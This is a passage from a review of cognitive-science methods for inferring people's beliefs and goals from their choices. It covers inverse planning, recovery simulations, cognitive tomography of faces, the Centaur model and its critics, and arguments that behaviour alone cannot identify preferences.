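Even if the rewards are known, one task is seldom enough to identify a user's beliefs. If the user is always trying to reach the same target, a program can explain every action by supposing that the user expected it to lead straight there. This explanation fails with several targets, because the user presses the same key in the same place to reach different targets and must expect the same result each time. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the inferred beliefs to results that some real action could produce. The program could then infer that a user thinks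 the left key moves the cursor down, but not that it moves the cursor across the whole screen.

The method was tested on simulated users whose beliefs were known. In one test, users on a grid of 49 squares had scrambled beliefs about what the four direction keys did. The method recovered these beliefs more accurately as the number of different targets grew, and it did better when the scrambling was the same on every square than when it varied. In another test, a simulated user steered an object as if it had no inertia, so the object kept overshooting the target. The method correctly inferred that this user thought the keys set the object's speed, when they actually set its acceleration.

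In a further simulation, Reddy and colleagues showed that ignoring people's false beliefs can lead to wrong inferences about their goals. A standard program inferred the wrong rewards when it treated users with scrambled keys as if they knew what each key did. The inferred rewards were accurate when the researchers first estimated the users' beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

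Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The researchers considered 100 random configurations of the game's physics and looked for the mixture under which people's play would have been closest to optimal. Of the parameters, game speed mattered most, and the inferred speed was slower than the real one.

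The researchers then used the inferred physics to help people play. When a player pressed a key, the program worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go next, and chose the action that would bring it closest to there under the real physics. Players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

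Reddy and colleagues say this gives them confidence in the inferred beliefs, but it is also plausible that players understood the physics and were too slow to keep up. Their play would then look optimal for a slower game, and any assistance that slowed the spacecraft would help them. The study's assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. The study compared this assistance only with no assistance, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from inferring players' beliefs correctly.

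The program assisted each player using data from previous players, and when the researchers later fitted a model to that player's own unassisted games, it came out the same. The players might all have shared one false belief about gravity, but slow reactions to a fast game seem a likelier explanation, because nearly everyone has them, while people often differ in their false beliefs, as the thermostat interviews showed. Pausing the game and asking players to mark where the spacecraft will be in two seconds would test their beliefs better.

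### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Reddy and colleagues needed tasks with known rewards, which is a problem for anyone studying animals or everyday behaviour. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tries to infer both the transition model and the reward from the same record of behaviour, even when the animal can't see everything that matters. It assumes that the animal knows how the task is structured and acts sensibly on its beliefs, but may be wrong about the values of the task's parameters.

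In their task, an animal moves between two boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears from it at random, at fixed rates. Each box shows a colour that gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside, and the animal presses a button to open it. Walking and pressing both have costs. The animal's belief *b* gives a probability to each possible state of a box, and each new observation *o* changes it as follows:

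*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*), summing over previous states *s*

The sum is what the animal expects before it looks, and *O* is the probability of seeing that colour in each state. Since beliefs change by a fixed rule, the planner can treat each belief as the animal's situation and work out the best action for it.

A false belief can change when the simulated animal presses. In one of the simulated boxes, food appeared in the empty box with probability 0.15 at each time step and disappeared from the full box with probability 0.05. The animal believed these probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Two steps after emptying the box, and ignoring the colours, it would estimate the chance of new food at 34%, when the true chance was 27%. Suppose the animal presses as soon as its estimate exceeds the cost of pressing, which was 0.3 (the food being worth 1). It would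 press after two steps, while an animal with correct beliefs would wait for three. But an animal with correct beliefs and a pressing cost of 0.25 would also press after two steps.

A record of many decisions gives the researcher more information, because the colours and the other box raise and lower the animal's belief. Wu and colleagues simulated 5,000 time steps and used an algorithm that alternates between estimating what the animal believed at each moment, given the current guess at the parameters, and improving that guess. The estimated beliefs and most of the estimated parameters were close to the real ones. The remaining errors partly cancelled out, because the fitted model overestimated both how often food would be available and the penalty for pressing. A new simulated animal with the fitted parameters took each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time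 in each place and left similar gaps between presses.

Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data, so these parameters may be identifiable but hard to estimate in practice. They also tested the method on simulated animals that planned as it assumed. In a simulation, the researcher knows exactly what the animal saw. Real animals might look away, forget, or follow a routine.

Other researchers have applied related methods to people. In *continuous psychophysics*, someone follows a moving target with a mouse, so each trial yields a long series of movements instead of one yes-or-no answer. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* describes how to use these movements to estimate several things, including how precisely the person sees the target and the cursor, how much effort they are willing to make, how variable their movements are,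 and how their beliefs about the target's motion differ from its actual motion. Estimating them together matters because the cursor could lag behind the target due to poor eyesight or reluctance to move.

A 2018 study by Kaushik Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues tested two explanations for why people who steered through a virtual landscape to a remembered target tended to travel past it. They might have underestimated their speed because they expected to be moving slowly, or they might have gradually lost track of how far they had come. The model with a false expectation about speed fitted better. It also predicted that people would stop short over long enough distances, which the researchers confirmed. That result is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the researchers had not used the reversal to choose the model.

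Researchers can also check whether they are inferring a goal correctly by telling people which goal to pursue. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, people and monkeys balanced a virtual object, which they could do in more than one way. The researchers simulated two control objectives to see how the resulting movements would differ. They showed that they could use these differences to identify which objective people had been told to pursue, before applying the method to the monkeys, who could not be instructed.

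Studies suggest that the quantities in these models affect natural behaviour. *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* reports that the foraging of three freely moving macaques depended on the timing and frequency of rewards, the reliability of the cues and the effort of acting. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a review, makes a similar case for eye movements. In one task, people watched two locations for events whose probabilities kept changing. Where they looked depended on what they currently expected, since the image contained no cues about where to look.

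### When the assumed planner is wrong

All these methods depend on the assumed model of planning. The softmax rule covers only one kind of mistake, in which a person evaluates every option correctly but occasionally chooses a worse one. Somebody who locks themselves out of the house has usually made a different kind of mistake, because each step seemed fine and they never thought about the keys.

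Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, give an example from a maze game in which players collect a gem. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one animation, the player wants a red gem behind two doors. He uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys he needs, and gets stuck at the second. People watching can tell that he wants the red gem as soon as the first door opens. Inference with the softmax planner instead lowers the probability of the red gem and favours a yellow gem, the only one he can now reach without a key, because a softmax planner seeking the red gem would be unlikely to waste the key.

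A wrong model of planning can distort the beliefs we infer in the same way. Suppose we know that the player wants the red gem and ask what he believes about the maze. If our model assumes perfect foresight, we would infer that he thought the second door was unlocked, or that one key would open both. But he may have known how the doors worked and planned only a few steps ahead.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, had already proposed a planner with limited foresight. It searches through possible sequences of actions until it has examined a certain number of situations, which varies at random, then carries out the best partial plan it has found. It makes a new plan when it reaches the end of the old one or when something unexpected happens. While searching, it chooses which situation *s* to explore next with a probability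 proportional to:

exp(−*f*(*s*) / *γ*), where *f*(*s*) is the cost of getting to *s* plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal

In this formula, *γ* measures how erratic the search is. If the rough estimate ignores locked doors, the planner will sometimes walk up to one without a key, as people do.

To infer a goal, the method keeps many hypotheses at once, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each new action, it discards hypotheses that fit badly and extends the rest. Because it doesn't work out the best action for every situation in advance, preparation for the maze game took about 3 seconds, compared with 55 minutes for a standard softmax planner.

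Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method's inferences with the judgements of eight people and found a correlation of 0.89, against 0.51 for a softmax planner. They also had five people play towards goals the researchers knew, a more demanding test that Baker and colleagues could not run. Three quarters of the way through, the method ranked the right gem first out of three in 79% of games. In a second game, where players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it ranked the right word first in 73%.

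The more human-like planner was not always more accurate. On simulated maze games, it inferred the right goal 74% of the time at the same stage, while a softmax planner scored 80% if the researchers gave it the paths beforehand. The human-like planner's accuracy also depended on its settings. It fell from 73% to 53% in the maze when simulated players gave up searching much sooner than its settings assumed, and from 87% to 43% in the block game when players judged distance to the goal more crudely than assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is partly because such players behave almost at random, which would make their goals hard to infer with any planner.

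Alanqary and colleagues added two more kinds of error. A player may briefly confuse the goal with something similar, or make a slip while carrying out a good plan. In the block game, a player trying to spell "pear" spells "paer" and then corrects it. Once the letters are stacked, people watching correctly guess "pear", while the softmax planner rates "reap" as more likely because it is fewer moves away. With all three kinds of error included, the model's inferences in the block game correlated with people's at 0.86.

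People were much better at inferring the goal than at explaining the error. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the player had made a mistake, 81% noticed one in the maze game and 70% in the block game, but they identified slips as slips only 20% of the time. This is a concern for researchers trying to recover mental models, because they need to know whether an error came from a false belief, a short-sighted plan or a slip.

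Models of limited planning do not settle that question either. Alanqary and colleagues assume that the player and the observer share the same model of the maze, which rules out false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues assume that people plan almost optimally, which rules out short-sightedness, though they acknowledge that a person who knows the real physics may still plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. Under either assumption the program will give a clear answer, partly because the assumption excludes the other explanation.

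Work published in 2025 has made inverse planning easier to apply but has not removed this problem. Lance Ying and colleagues extended the maze experiments to beliefs by having people watch a player search boxes for keys and rate statements about what the player thought the boxes contained. An inverse-planning model predicted the ratings well, but this is again evidence about observers. Zhining Zhang and colleagues' AutoToM uses a language model to read a description of someone's behaviour, propose which beliefs and goals to consider, and estimate the probabilities for Bayes' rule. If the answer remains uncertain, the system adds further mental states or looks further back in the story. This removes much of the work of writing a planner by hand. But Zhang and colleagues tested it mainly on made-up situations with an answer key, and a language model whose estimates presuppose sensible behaviour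 could make the same mistake about the locked door as the softmax planner.

For the player in the maze, a direct question might work better than a more elaborate planner. Before he moves, the researcher could ask what would happen if he used his key on the first door. If he says the second door would open too, he has a false belief about the maze. If he says he would be stuck, he understands the maze but had not thought that far ahead, though the question will probably prompt him to fetch the other keys.

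## Checking a recovered model: simulated data, new tasks and neural networks

A program that searches for the beliefs that best explain someone's behaviour will always find some, even if its assumptions about how that person chooses are wrong. Researchers therefore need to check the result. They can test the method on simulated people whose mental models they know, use the recovered model to predict behaviour in a different task, or compare its predictions with those of a flexible neural network.

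### Why a good fit is weak evidence

In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that a theory gains little support from fitting data unless we know which results it could not have fit. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any data. Researchers can guard against this by testing the model on choices they didn't use to fit it, but this test can't distinguish between two models that predict the same choices.

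A model can also fit the average well but describe hardly anybody. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked on tasks with an AI system's help. After each answer, people learned whether it was right and reported, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely they thought the system was to be right in future. On average, their reports moved about half as far as Bayes' rule implied (a slope of 0.49), so a model in which everybody updates half as far as the rule implies would look reasonable. But 67% of the reports did not move at all, and the rest moved nearly as far as the rule implied (a slope of 0.95). Excluding the reports that did not move may inflate the 0.95, but the average clearly mixes two very different responses to feedback.

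### Recovering a model that researchers planted

In a recovery simulation, a researcher simulates a person with a known mental model doing the task for as many trials as real participants will do, then fits every candidate model to the simulated behaviour. Repeating this shows how often the comparison selects the true model. If it often selects a wrong one, it will probably do the same with real participants, and nobody will notice because their true mental models are unknown.

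Biswas and colleagues had 18 candidate models of how people revise their opinion of the AI system. Each person did three tasks of only ten trials each, and the researchers classified each set of ten reports separately. To check how far they could trust the classifications, they simulated 25 sets of ten reports from each of several models.

| How the simulated person revised their opinion | True model won |
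|---|---|
| Never changed it | 60% |
| Changed it only after strong enough evidence | 48% |
| Weighed the system's successes and failures differently | 40% |
| Stayed close to the previous report | 16% |
| Three other variants of Bayesian updating | 4–8% |

Choosing among 18 models at random would be right about 6% of the time, so the method did no better than guessing for the variants in the last row. It misclassified even a person who never changed their mind in 40% of simulations, presumably because several other models can also produce a nearly flat line. The percentages are rough because there were only 25 simulations per model.

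In the real data, the no-change model won most often, in 233 of 656 sets of reports. The table shows that this model wins 60% of the time when it is true, but the probability that those 233 classifications are right also depends on how often it wins when it is false. If there were only two models, equally common, and the no-change model won 30% of the time when it was false, it would be the true model in 67% of its wins (0.6 / 0.9). Biswas and colleagues sensibly treat the winning models as descriptions of patterns in the reports and don't use them to diagnose individuals. They also point out that a report may stay the same because the person's belief didn't change, because it changed too little to be worth moving the slider, or because the person rounds their answers.

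### Identifiable but barely estimable

More trials would help, but sometimes an experiment would need far more than it could include. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated people choosing between options that could each lead to a bad, middling or good outcome. The bad outcome was worth 0 to them and the good one 1. The researcher had to estimate how much the middling outcome was worth to the person, how likely the person thought each outcome was, and how reliably they chose the better option.

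When a person has to judge the chances themselves, it is hard to separate their values from their beliefs, as it was with the student looking for Mexican food. One solution is to add lotteries with stated odds, so that the person's own beliefs about the chances don't affect those choices. Helzner proves that if the lotteries are varied enough, the value of the middling outcome is identifiable, meaning that unlimited choices between the lotteries would determine it.

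Helzner then checked how much the lotteries helped in 100 simulated datasets. One version of the experiment had 50 choices in which people judged the chances themselves, and another replaced 25 of these with lotteries. The lotteries narrowed the range of plausible values for the middling outcome by only about 0.8% and did not measurably change the average error in estimating it. By contrast, going from 25 to 50 choices of the original kind cut the error in estimating how reliably people choose by 27.1%, with a wide uncertainty range (15% to 38.5%).

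A calculation shows why 25 lotteries reveal so little. Suppose a person must choose between the middling outcome for certain and an even chance of the good or bad one. Somebody who values the middling outcome at 0.5 is indifferent and will choose it half the time. Under the softmax rule with a sensitivity of 1, which is typical of Helzner's simulated people, somebody who values it at 0.75 will choose it 56% of the time. Over 25 choices, that is a difference of between one and two choices. A researcher would need about 500 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

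A common check on statistical software is whether its 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. This check would not reveal the problem. Helzner's estimates passed it, but so would those of a program that learned nothing from the data. For example, if the value of the middling outcome is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a program that always gives the range 0.05 to 0.95 will be right 90% of the time.

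Recovery simulations are also limited because the simulated people usually behave as one of the candidate models predicts. Passing such a test shows that the method can tell the candidates apart, but real people may not resemble any of them. Doroudi and Brunskill's test was more demanding because their simulated pupils improved gradually while the fitted model assumed a sudden jump, and the model failed badly.

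### From familiar faces to the odd one out

If a recovered belief is a lasting part of how someone thinks, it should help predict what they do in a different task. In *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) tested this with faces, asking whether people use a single internal picture of what faces are like for different judgements, or whether each task produces its own habits of response.

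The researchers generated realistic faces by varying two dimensions of shape, which they took from three-dimensional scans of 200 people, so each face was a point on a square. They assumed that every participant has what they call a subjective distribution over this square, which is higher where faces are more common in that person's experience. This distribution describes which faces are likely, whereas a transition model describes what follows from an action, but inferring either from choices raises the same difficulties.

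Ten people each did two tasks of 1,000 trials. In the familiarity task, they saw two faces and chose the more familiar one. In the odd-one-out task, they saw three faces and had to pick the person who came from a different country from the other two.

Familiarity choices reflect the map fairly directly, because the researchers assumed that people usually choose the face at the higher point. In the odd-one-out task, they assumed that people treat two of the pictures as slightly distorted views of one face and the third as a different face, and work out which pairing is most likely. In 90% of trials, the three faces were equally far apart on the square, so distance gave little clue. In those trials, the chance that a given face is the odd one out is roughly proportional to the map's height at that face multiplied by its height halfway between the other two.

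Suppose the map has a height of 4 at face A, at face B and halfway between them. Its height is 1 at face C, and 2 halfway between C and either A or B. The products are 4 × 2 = 8 for A, 8 for B and 1 × 4 = 4 for C, so A and B each have a 40% chance of being the odd one out and C has 20%. C has the lowest chance, although it is the least familiar face, because somebody who knows many faces like A and B will tend to see a small difference between them as a difference between two people, but attribute the same difference between unfamiliar faces to poor perception.

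For each person and task, a program searched for maps that made the person's answers probable. It allowed for blurred perception, erratic choices, lapses of attention and a preference for one part of the screen. Many maps had several peaks, and the maps differed greatly from person to person. Each person's maps from the two tasks were more alike than different people's maps from the same task.

Houlsby and colleagues then fitted the maps to 700 trials of each task and used them to predict people's answers in the other 300. They also used each person's map from one task to predict that person's answers in the other. All the predictions were clearly better than chance, which is 50% for two faces and 33% for three.

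Participants were too inconsistent for any method to predict their choices perfectly. On repeated trials, they gave the same answer 76% of the time in the familiarity task and 62% of the time in the odd-one-out task. Someone who chooses a particular face with a probability of 0.86 will give the same answer twice about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), so even an ideal method could predict only about 86% of the familiarity choices. The limit for the odd-one-out task is about 77%. Predictions came very close to the limit in the familiarity task. Maps from the familiarity task predicted odd-one-out answers as accurately as maps from the odd-one-out task itself did.

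The researchers compared the maps with several alternatives.

| Alternative | How well it predicted |
|---|---|
| Choosing the most familiar or the least familiar face as the odd one out | Worse, and sometimes close to chance |
| Replacing each map with a single smooth hill that had the same centre and spread | Worse in both tasks |
| Using another participant's map | At or below chance |
| A general-purpose program that learned to predict choices from faces without any map | Worse for familiarity and probably for the odd one out (p = 0.076) |

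The general-purpose program had no map to carry over, so it could not make predictions across tasks. In simulations with far more data, it eventually predicted better within a task, as expected of a flexible method. The map therefore allowed the researchers to learn more from a limited number of answers, and it also applied to judgements of a different kind.

### What a successful transfer supports

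The experiment makes it unlikely that the maps were by-products of how people respond in one task, because they also predicted the same person's answers to a different question. This is considerably stronger evidence than a good fit. Few of the studies in earlier sections attempted this check, let alone passed it.

The transfer was not completely independent, though. Familiarity choices alone cannot determine the map, because a steep map with erratic choices predicts exactly the same behaviour as a flatter map with steadier ones. The researchers therefore took estimates of how erratic each person was from the odd-one-out task, then used the resulting map to predict answers in that same task. Predictions in the other direction did not need this step and also beat chance.

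The transfer also doesn't show what form the map takes in the person's head. Someone who compares each new face with hundreds of remembered ones would behave much as if they had a map that was highest where many remembered faces lie. Both tasks also used the same two dimensions of face shape, which the researchers had chosen. A person might organise faces quite differently and still give answers that look orderly when plotted on those two dimensions.

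An experiment published in 2024 applied a similar test to everyday concepts. Participants looked at images made from random mixtures of visual features taken from a neural network that recognises objects. No object was clearly visible, but participants wrote down what they thought they saw, most often grass, sky or a tree. A program learned which features went with which meanings and used this to draw a picture for any word, including words that nobody had written.

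Other participants then had to choose the right label for each picture from two options. They were right 88% of the time for the 250 words people had used most and 74% of the time for 100 other common words. When another group had to name 100 pictures without options, the right word was the most common answer for 37 of them.

The researchers also used the pictures' underlying features to predict behaviour in a new task, in which people had arranged written words so that those with similar meanings were close together. The similarity between two concepts' features correlated with these arrangements at 0.56. The correlation was only 0.48 for a measure based on how people use the words in text, even though the instructions had asked people to judge meaning and not appearance.

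This shows that the reconstructions contain something people generally share. They reveal less about any one person, because they combined many participants' answers and predicted the judgements of a group. To reconstruct individuals' concepts separately, the researchers had eight people do 750 trials each. Reconstructions from the same person's data correlated at only 0.22, compared with 0.11 for different people. The differences between people seem real, but each person's reconstruction is very noisy. People may also recognise a picture of a tree that looks quite unlike their own idea of one, just as they recognise a child's drawing.

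### Centaur

Repeating trials, as Houlsby and colleagues did, gives a direct estimate of how predictable people are. It doesn't work when people are learning, because they know more the second time. A flexible neural network can provide another estimate. If it predicts people's choices much better than a theory does, the theory is missing something. The network's accuracy is only a minimum for how predictable people are, since a better network might predict their choices more accurately.

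Centaur is the largest attempt at such a network. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by training the language model Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, written out as text and containing over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). For the main test, they held back 10% of the participants in each experiment and compared Centaur with existing cognitive models designed for particular kinds of task.

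Centaur outperformed the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Its average error score was 0.44, and theirs was 0.56. This means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Part of this advantage may arise because each cognitive model used one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur receives a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one and can adjust to that individual.

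Binz and colleagues also tried experiments unlike those in the training data. The error scores were as follows.

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama before training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar two-step choice task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options, after similar tasks with two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

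The cognitive model did very badly with three options. Guessing at random would have scored 1.10, so the parameters fitted to the two-option task were almost useless. Centaur looks impressive by the standard of the face experiment, because what it learned from some tasks helped it predict behaviour in others. But nobody can yet say what Centaur transfers from one task to another, as Houlsby and colleagues could for their own model.

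### Behaviour without a theory

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise the dataset but regard Centaur as a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. They object mainly that it proposes no mechanism. A theory of memory rules out some results. For example, no serious theory predicts that people remember long lists of words better than short ones. But if people did, the same training could have taught Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, to predict that. Roberts and Pashler made the same complaint about good fits, which are weak evidence for a model that could have fitted other results as well.

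Binz and colleagues had reported that the trained Centaur model doesn't fit everything equally well. In a study where people had to predict the moves of either humans or an artificial agent in simple economic games, Centaur predicted the human moves with 64% accuracy and the agent's with only 35%. This test doesn't address Orr and colleagues' objection, which concerns what the network could have learned from other data.

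Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues looked for ways in which Centaur behaves unlike people. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), they found that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven, and that it would give reaction times of one millisecond. Other researchers replaced the instructions for several tasks with misleading ones, and on some of them Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from patterns in a person's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, rather than from information about the task. Predictions made this way could be accurate, but we would learn very little from them about what people believe.

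The comparison with people is also indirect. Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur reads a written version of each experiment, while the original participants often saw pictures and had to respond in time. Nobody has given the written versions to people to see whether they behave the same way.

O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, reported similar doubts among other cognitive scientists. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises further theoretical concerns about inferring that a model works like the mind because it reproduces behaviour. Binz and colleagues do have some evidence beyond behaviour, since Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. Orr and colleagues consider this match between network and brain too speculative to provide much support.

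The two sides disagree less than the titles of these papers suggest. As Orr and colleagues note, an early version of the Centaur paper called the model the first true unified model of human cognition, and the published version is more cautious. It concludes that the next step is to turn the model into a theory, so Binz and colleagues don't claim to have recovered how people think. The two sides still disagree about whether a model like Centaur helps anyone to do so.

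### Using a network to improve a readable model

Binz and colleagues give an example. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, who differed in reliability, approved of them. Binz and colleagues gave the data to the language model DeepSeek-R1, which produced the rule that people choose the product with more approvals and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule explained the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but Centaur still predicted them much better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better.

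The researchers then examined choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert approved of it, which suggested that people weigh the number of approvals and the experts' reliability together. Suppose that, of four experts, only the most reliable approves of product A and only the two least reliable approve of product B. Counting approvals gives A 1 point and B 2. A second score values the experts' approvals at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from most to least reliable, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. If the count makes up 30% of the decision and the second score 70%, A totals 1 and B about 0.86, so A is preferred. A model that combined the two scores in this way scored 71.7, about as good as Centaur.

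This is a much better use of Centaur than treating it as a theory. The researchers used the network to show that the choices contained a pattern nobody had explained, and then found an explanation that people can read and criticise. But they revised their model after looking at its errors and then judged it on the same participants, so it needs testing on new ones. Even if it passes, people may not be calculating a weighted average, because someone who counts approvals on some occasions and follows the best expert on others could make similar choices.

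### Tiny networks and programs that write models

Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar took nearly the opposite approach in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Nature, 2025). A recurrent network keeps numbers in memory and updates them after each trial. Large networks may keep hundreds of these numbers, but Ji-An and colleagues used networks that kept between one and four. They fitted the networks to individual animals and people in six tasks where the participant learns from rewards. The tiny networks often predicted choices better than standard cognitive models, and about as well as larger networks.

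If a network with two units predicts as well as one with many, then two numbers are enough to summarise whatever in the participant's past visibly affects their next choice. Researchers can also understand a network this small. If it has a single unit, they can graph how much each possible outcome changes the participant's preference, depending on how strong that preference already was. They can draw the same graph for any existing theory and see where the two differ. For example, in a simple theory of learning from rewards, each reward moves the preference a fixed fraction of the way towards its limit, which appears on the graph as a straight line. If the participant's graph is curved, the theory is wrong to treat that fraction as fixed.

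A tiny network therefore comes closer than Centaur to recovering something about the individual. It recovers a policy and the memory that policy depends on. A rat that returns to the left lever after a reward may now value that lever more, or it may have concluded that left is currently the good side. In either case, the network stores one number for the rat's preference. The shape of the graph can sometimes help distinguish the two explanations, but only if the researcher can say what shape each would produce.

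Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues tried to get readable theories directly. In their 2025 paper *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, a language model writes short computer programs that predict a participant's next choice. The system scores each program against real data, keeps the better ones and prompts the language model to improve on them. The researchers applied it to data from humans, rats and fruit flies learning which of several options gives the most reward. For each species, it found programs that predicted choices better than the best models researchers had written by hand.

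These programs avoid one of Orr and colleagues' complaints, because each states a definite mechanism that could turn out to be wrong. Unlike the diagnosis of subtraction bugs, they also don't depend on a fixed list of candidates. But the search selects programs only for how well they predict, and many different programs may predict almost equally well, so small chance patterns in the data could determine which one scores best. A readable program can also seem more convincing than it should. A language model may name a variable "confidence" because programmers often use that name, even if the variable only counts how many times the rat has pressed the same lever.

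## Why the same behaviour fits different beliefs and goals

Bill disliked waste, so he sometimes used his thermostat as someone who believed the feedback theory would. For a simple decision, we can calculate how strong such a dislike must be to hide a given belief.

### How dislike of waste can hide a belief

Suppose a man comes home to a cold house and has to decide whether to turn the thermostat to maximum. Like Bill, he may think this heats the house faster, but he also dislikes waste. Let *p* be how likely he thinks it is that the maximum setting heats faster, *b* how much he values faster heating, and *c* how much he dislikes the waste. (The letters have these meanings only in this example.) The maximum setting then seems worth *pb* − *c* to him, and the softmax rule gives:

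log-odds of choosing the maximum = *k*(*pb* − *c*)

Here *k* measures how consistently he chooses the option that seems better to him. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and positive log-odds mean a higher chance.

With *k* = 1 and *b* = 10, a man who is almost sure that the maximum heats faster (*p* = 0.9) and strongly dislikes waste (*c* = 9) has log-odds of 9 − 9 = 0, so he turns the dial to maximum on half of all cold evenings. So does a man who thinks faster heating very unlikely (*p* = 0.1) but hardly minds waste (*c* = 1). We couldn't tell from their settings which man holds which belief, however many evenings we recorded.

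A researcher can separate them by changing the stakes. If *b* and *c* are in pounds, offering £2 for every evening on which the maximum setting actually heats the house faster raises *b* to 12. The man with the strong belief now has log-odds of 10.8 − 9 = 1.8 and chooses the maximum 86% of the time. The doubter has log-odds of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and chooses it 55% of the time. Over 20 evenings, a researcher who inferred a strong belief from 15 or more maximum settings would misclassify each man only about 5% of the time.

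This works only if the researcher knows *k*. The table adds two more men, who choose more consistently.

| Consistency *k* | Belief *p* | Dislike of waste *c* | Chooses maximum, *b* = 10 | Chooses maximum, *b* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 86% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 50% | 86% |

The last man doubts that the maximum heats faster, yet he responds to the £2 exactly as the believer does. Offering other amounts would not distinguish the two. The log-odds equal (*kp*)*b* − *kc*, a straight line in *b*, so we can estimate the products *kp* and *kc* from the choices, but not *k*, *p* and *c* separately.

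A researcher can estimate *k* by offering the man a bet with known odds. Suppose he chooses between £1 for certain and a ticket with an even chance of £4. The ticket is worth £2 on average, so his log-odds of taking it are *k* × (2 − 1) = *k*. He takes it 73% of the time if *k* is 1, 86% if it is 1.8, and practically always if it is 9. Once *k* is known, his response to the £2 gives *p*. The researcher doesn't need to know that *b* started at 10, because only the change matters. Without that starting value, different combinations of *b* and *c* can still fit his choices, but the estimate of his belief no longer depends on either.

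The method assumes that the man is as consistent with his thermostat as he is with bets, though he may think more carefully about money than about the dial. It also assumes that £4 is worth four times as much to him as £1. If he dislikes risk, he will refuse the ticket more often, and the researcher will underestimate *k* and overestimate *p*.

The £2 must also change only *b*. A furnace with one speed never heats faster at a higher setting, so the man would never earn the money. If he were told each evening that he had earned nothing, he would soon stop believing in the valve theory, so the researcher would have to wait until the end to tell him. Finally, the man must be weighing costs and benefits. If he turns the dial out of habit, the offer won't affect him, and the researcher will conclude that *p* is 0, even if the man firmly believes the theory.

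### Goals that fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals if we assume nothing about how people turn their goals into actions. They call the process that turns goals into actions a planner. It combines what this report has called the transition model, the planning method and the noise, so it includes a person's biases and false beliefs. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and how the environment really works.

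If we assume nothing about how a person plans, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because we can pair the reward with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. The same proof works for beliefs. Any transition model, meaning the person's beliefs about what their actions will lead to, is compatible with the observed behaviour if the planner ignores that model.

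A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and describe three that are absurd but short:

- The person wants nothing and just acts this way.
- The person is rewarded for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person is penalised for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest penalty.

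A program that generates the person's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce any of these three explanations. Every other explanation must also generate the behaviour, so none can be much simpler.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation of behaviour is more complex than some implausible ones, because it has to include how biased each choice is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to include how much of each price came from this effect and how much from wanting the item. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so any judgement about this seems to add information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

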